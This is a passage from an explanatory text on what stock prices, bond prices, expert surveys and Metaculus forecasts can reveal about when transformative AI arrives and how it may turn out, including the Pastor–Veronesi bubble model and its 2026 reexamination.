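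Share prices can boom and then crash even when investors are rational and the technology succeeds. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, Pastor and Veronesi (2005) model an economy in which nobody knows how productive a new technology will be. At first only a few small firms use it, so if it fails, their shareholders lose money but the rest of the economy is barely affected. Good results raise these firms' share prices, but also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology, and a disappointment would then hurt everyone at once. Investors demand a higher return for taking that kind of risk, so they pay less for the shares.

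A share expected to pay $100 in ten years is worth about $61 today if investors require a return of 5% a year. If good news raises the expected payment to $120 and the required return to 8%, the share falls to about $56. In the model, investors never expect such a fall, but historians see the pattern because they study the technologies that succeeded.

Pastor and Veronesi find support for their theory in the internet boom and in American railways before the Civil War. In both cases, the new industry's shares fell further than other shares and became more sensitive to the overall market.

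Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with its original code and found that the crash depends on an artificial assumption that the economy must decide on one fixed date whether to adopt the technology. A little good news just before that date can change the decision from never adopting to adopting immediately, which makes the risk jump. When firms can adopt at any time, the risk builds up gradually and share prices keep rising. The earlier paper missed this because, for flexible adoption, it reported only the ratio of share prices to the value of firms' capital, which can fall while prices rise.

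The original theory also implies that, just before adoption, share prices should fall while expected profits are still growing. Gutierrez and Ready find that prices and expected profits fell together in the internet crash. They argue that AI should now be near the same stage, since adoption across the economy looks likely but uncertain, and they find that AI firms' share prices and profits are both rising. This counts only mildly against the theory, because the AI boom is one case and isn't over. If AI shares do crash while profits grow, Ruth should not assume that investors have stopped believing in the technology, because the theory predicts that pattern just before adoption.

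### Forecasts of arrival

Researchers can also ask people directly about AI, which avoids having to interpret prices. In a survey published in 2018, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2061. A 2022 survey of 738 researchers by AI Impacts, Grace's research group, gave about 2059, according to Chow and colleagues. The typical forecast had barely changed, although language models had improved a great deal between the two surveys.

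Some forecasters revised their expectations faster. Ajeya Cotra, whose method estimates when computers will match the computing power of the human brain, moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 in her 2020 forecast to 2040 in her 2022 forecast. On Metaculus, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 climbed steeply in the first half of 2022, rose again after ChatGPT's release that November, and was consistently above 95% by the autumn of 2023. Since then, even an impressive new model could hardly have raised it.

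The Metaculus date for a general AI system has repeatedly moved earlier and later, partly because the question requires a single system to pass a demanding conversation test, show general robotic ability and do well on tests of knowledge. Slow progress in robotics could move the date later even in a month when software improved faster than expected. Forecasts also depend on who is asked and how. In a survey led by the economist Anton Korinek, the median AI researcher expected human-level machine intelligence before 2050 and the median economist after 2070, but the wording of the question affected both answers.

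### Forecasts of how well it will go

The Forethought researchers' estimates showed that a transformative technology arriving earlier can be good or bad news for the long-run future, so readers can't tell from a forecaster's predicted arrival dates alone whether she has become more hopeful.

Questions about consequences are rarer. In the 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would result in human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. This is lower than the combined 25% chance of catastrophe or the vast bad future in Ruth's table if T arrives. The survey figure describes only researchers who chose to answer. It is also conditional on human-level AI being built, so it should not fall merely because AI seems further away.

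It also leaves out information Ruth needs to reach a verdict. Suppose two researchers both answer 10%. One thinks that without AI, war and engineered plagues would bring a 15% chance of an equally permanent disaster, while the other puts that chance at 2%. AI improves humanity's chances of avoiding disaster in the first researcher's view and worsens them in the second's. Neither answer covers how good the future would be if humanity survived. To measure how the news changed expectations, a survey would have to ask the same people for all of these numbers before and after it.

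Such questions also attract few forecasters. By June 2026, more than 1,900 people on Metaculus had forecast when general AI would arrive. Only 344 had forecast how long superintelligence would take to follow a weaker form of general AI, and 144 had forecast when world output would first grow by more than 30% in a year. Even that last question is about an economic boom, which could lead to any of the surviving futures in Ruth's table. Economists surveyed by the Centre for Macroeconomics in 2023 looked only a decade ahead. About 64% chose the answer that AI would raise global growth to 4–6% a year, though many commented that they expected a smaller rise.

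### Why these records stop after a few decades

The longest US government bonds mature in 30 years, and Chow and colleagues could look no further than 50 years ahead. Nobody sells a bond that pays out in the year 3000, and even if someone did, we could learn very little from its price about what investors expect. At a real interest rate of 2%, a promise of $1 billion in 1,000 years is worth about $2.50 today. If investors became twice as confident of receiving the money, the price would rise by only about $2.50.

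A bond's price also leaves out most of what would be lost if humanity went extinct. If humanity died out in 2050, an investor holding a bond due in 2055 would lose the same payment whether civilisation would otherwise have lasted another century or another million years. A permanent tyranny might not affect the price if the regime repaid its debts and bondholders could still spend the money.

Surveys have no such limit, since anyone can ask a researcher about the year 3000, but nobody can check the answer. Forecasters who predict elections or next year's AI systems find out within months whether they were right, and can learn which habits to drop. A forecaster who thinks T will probably lead to a good civilisation in a thousand years will never find out, and neither will the people deciding whether to trust her.
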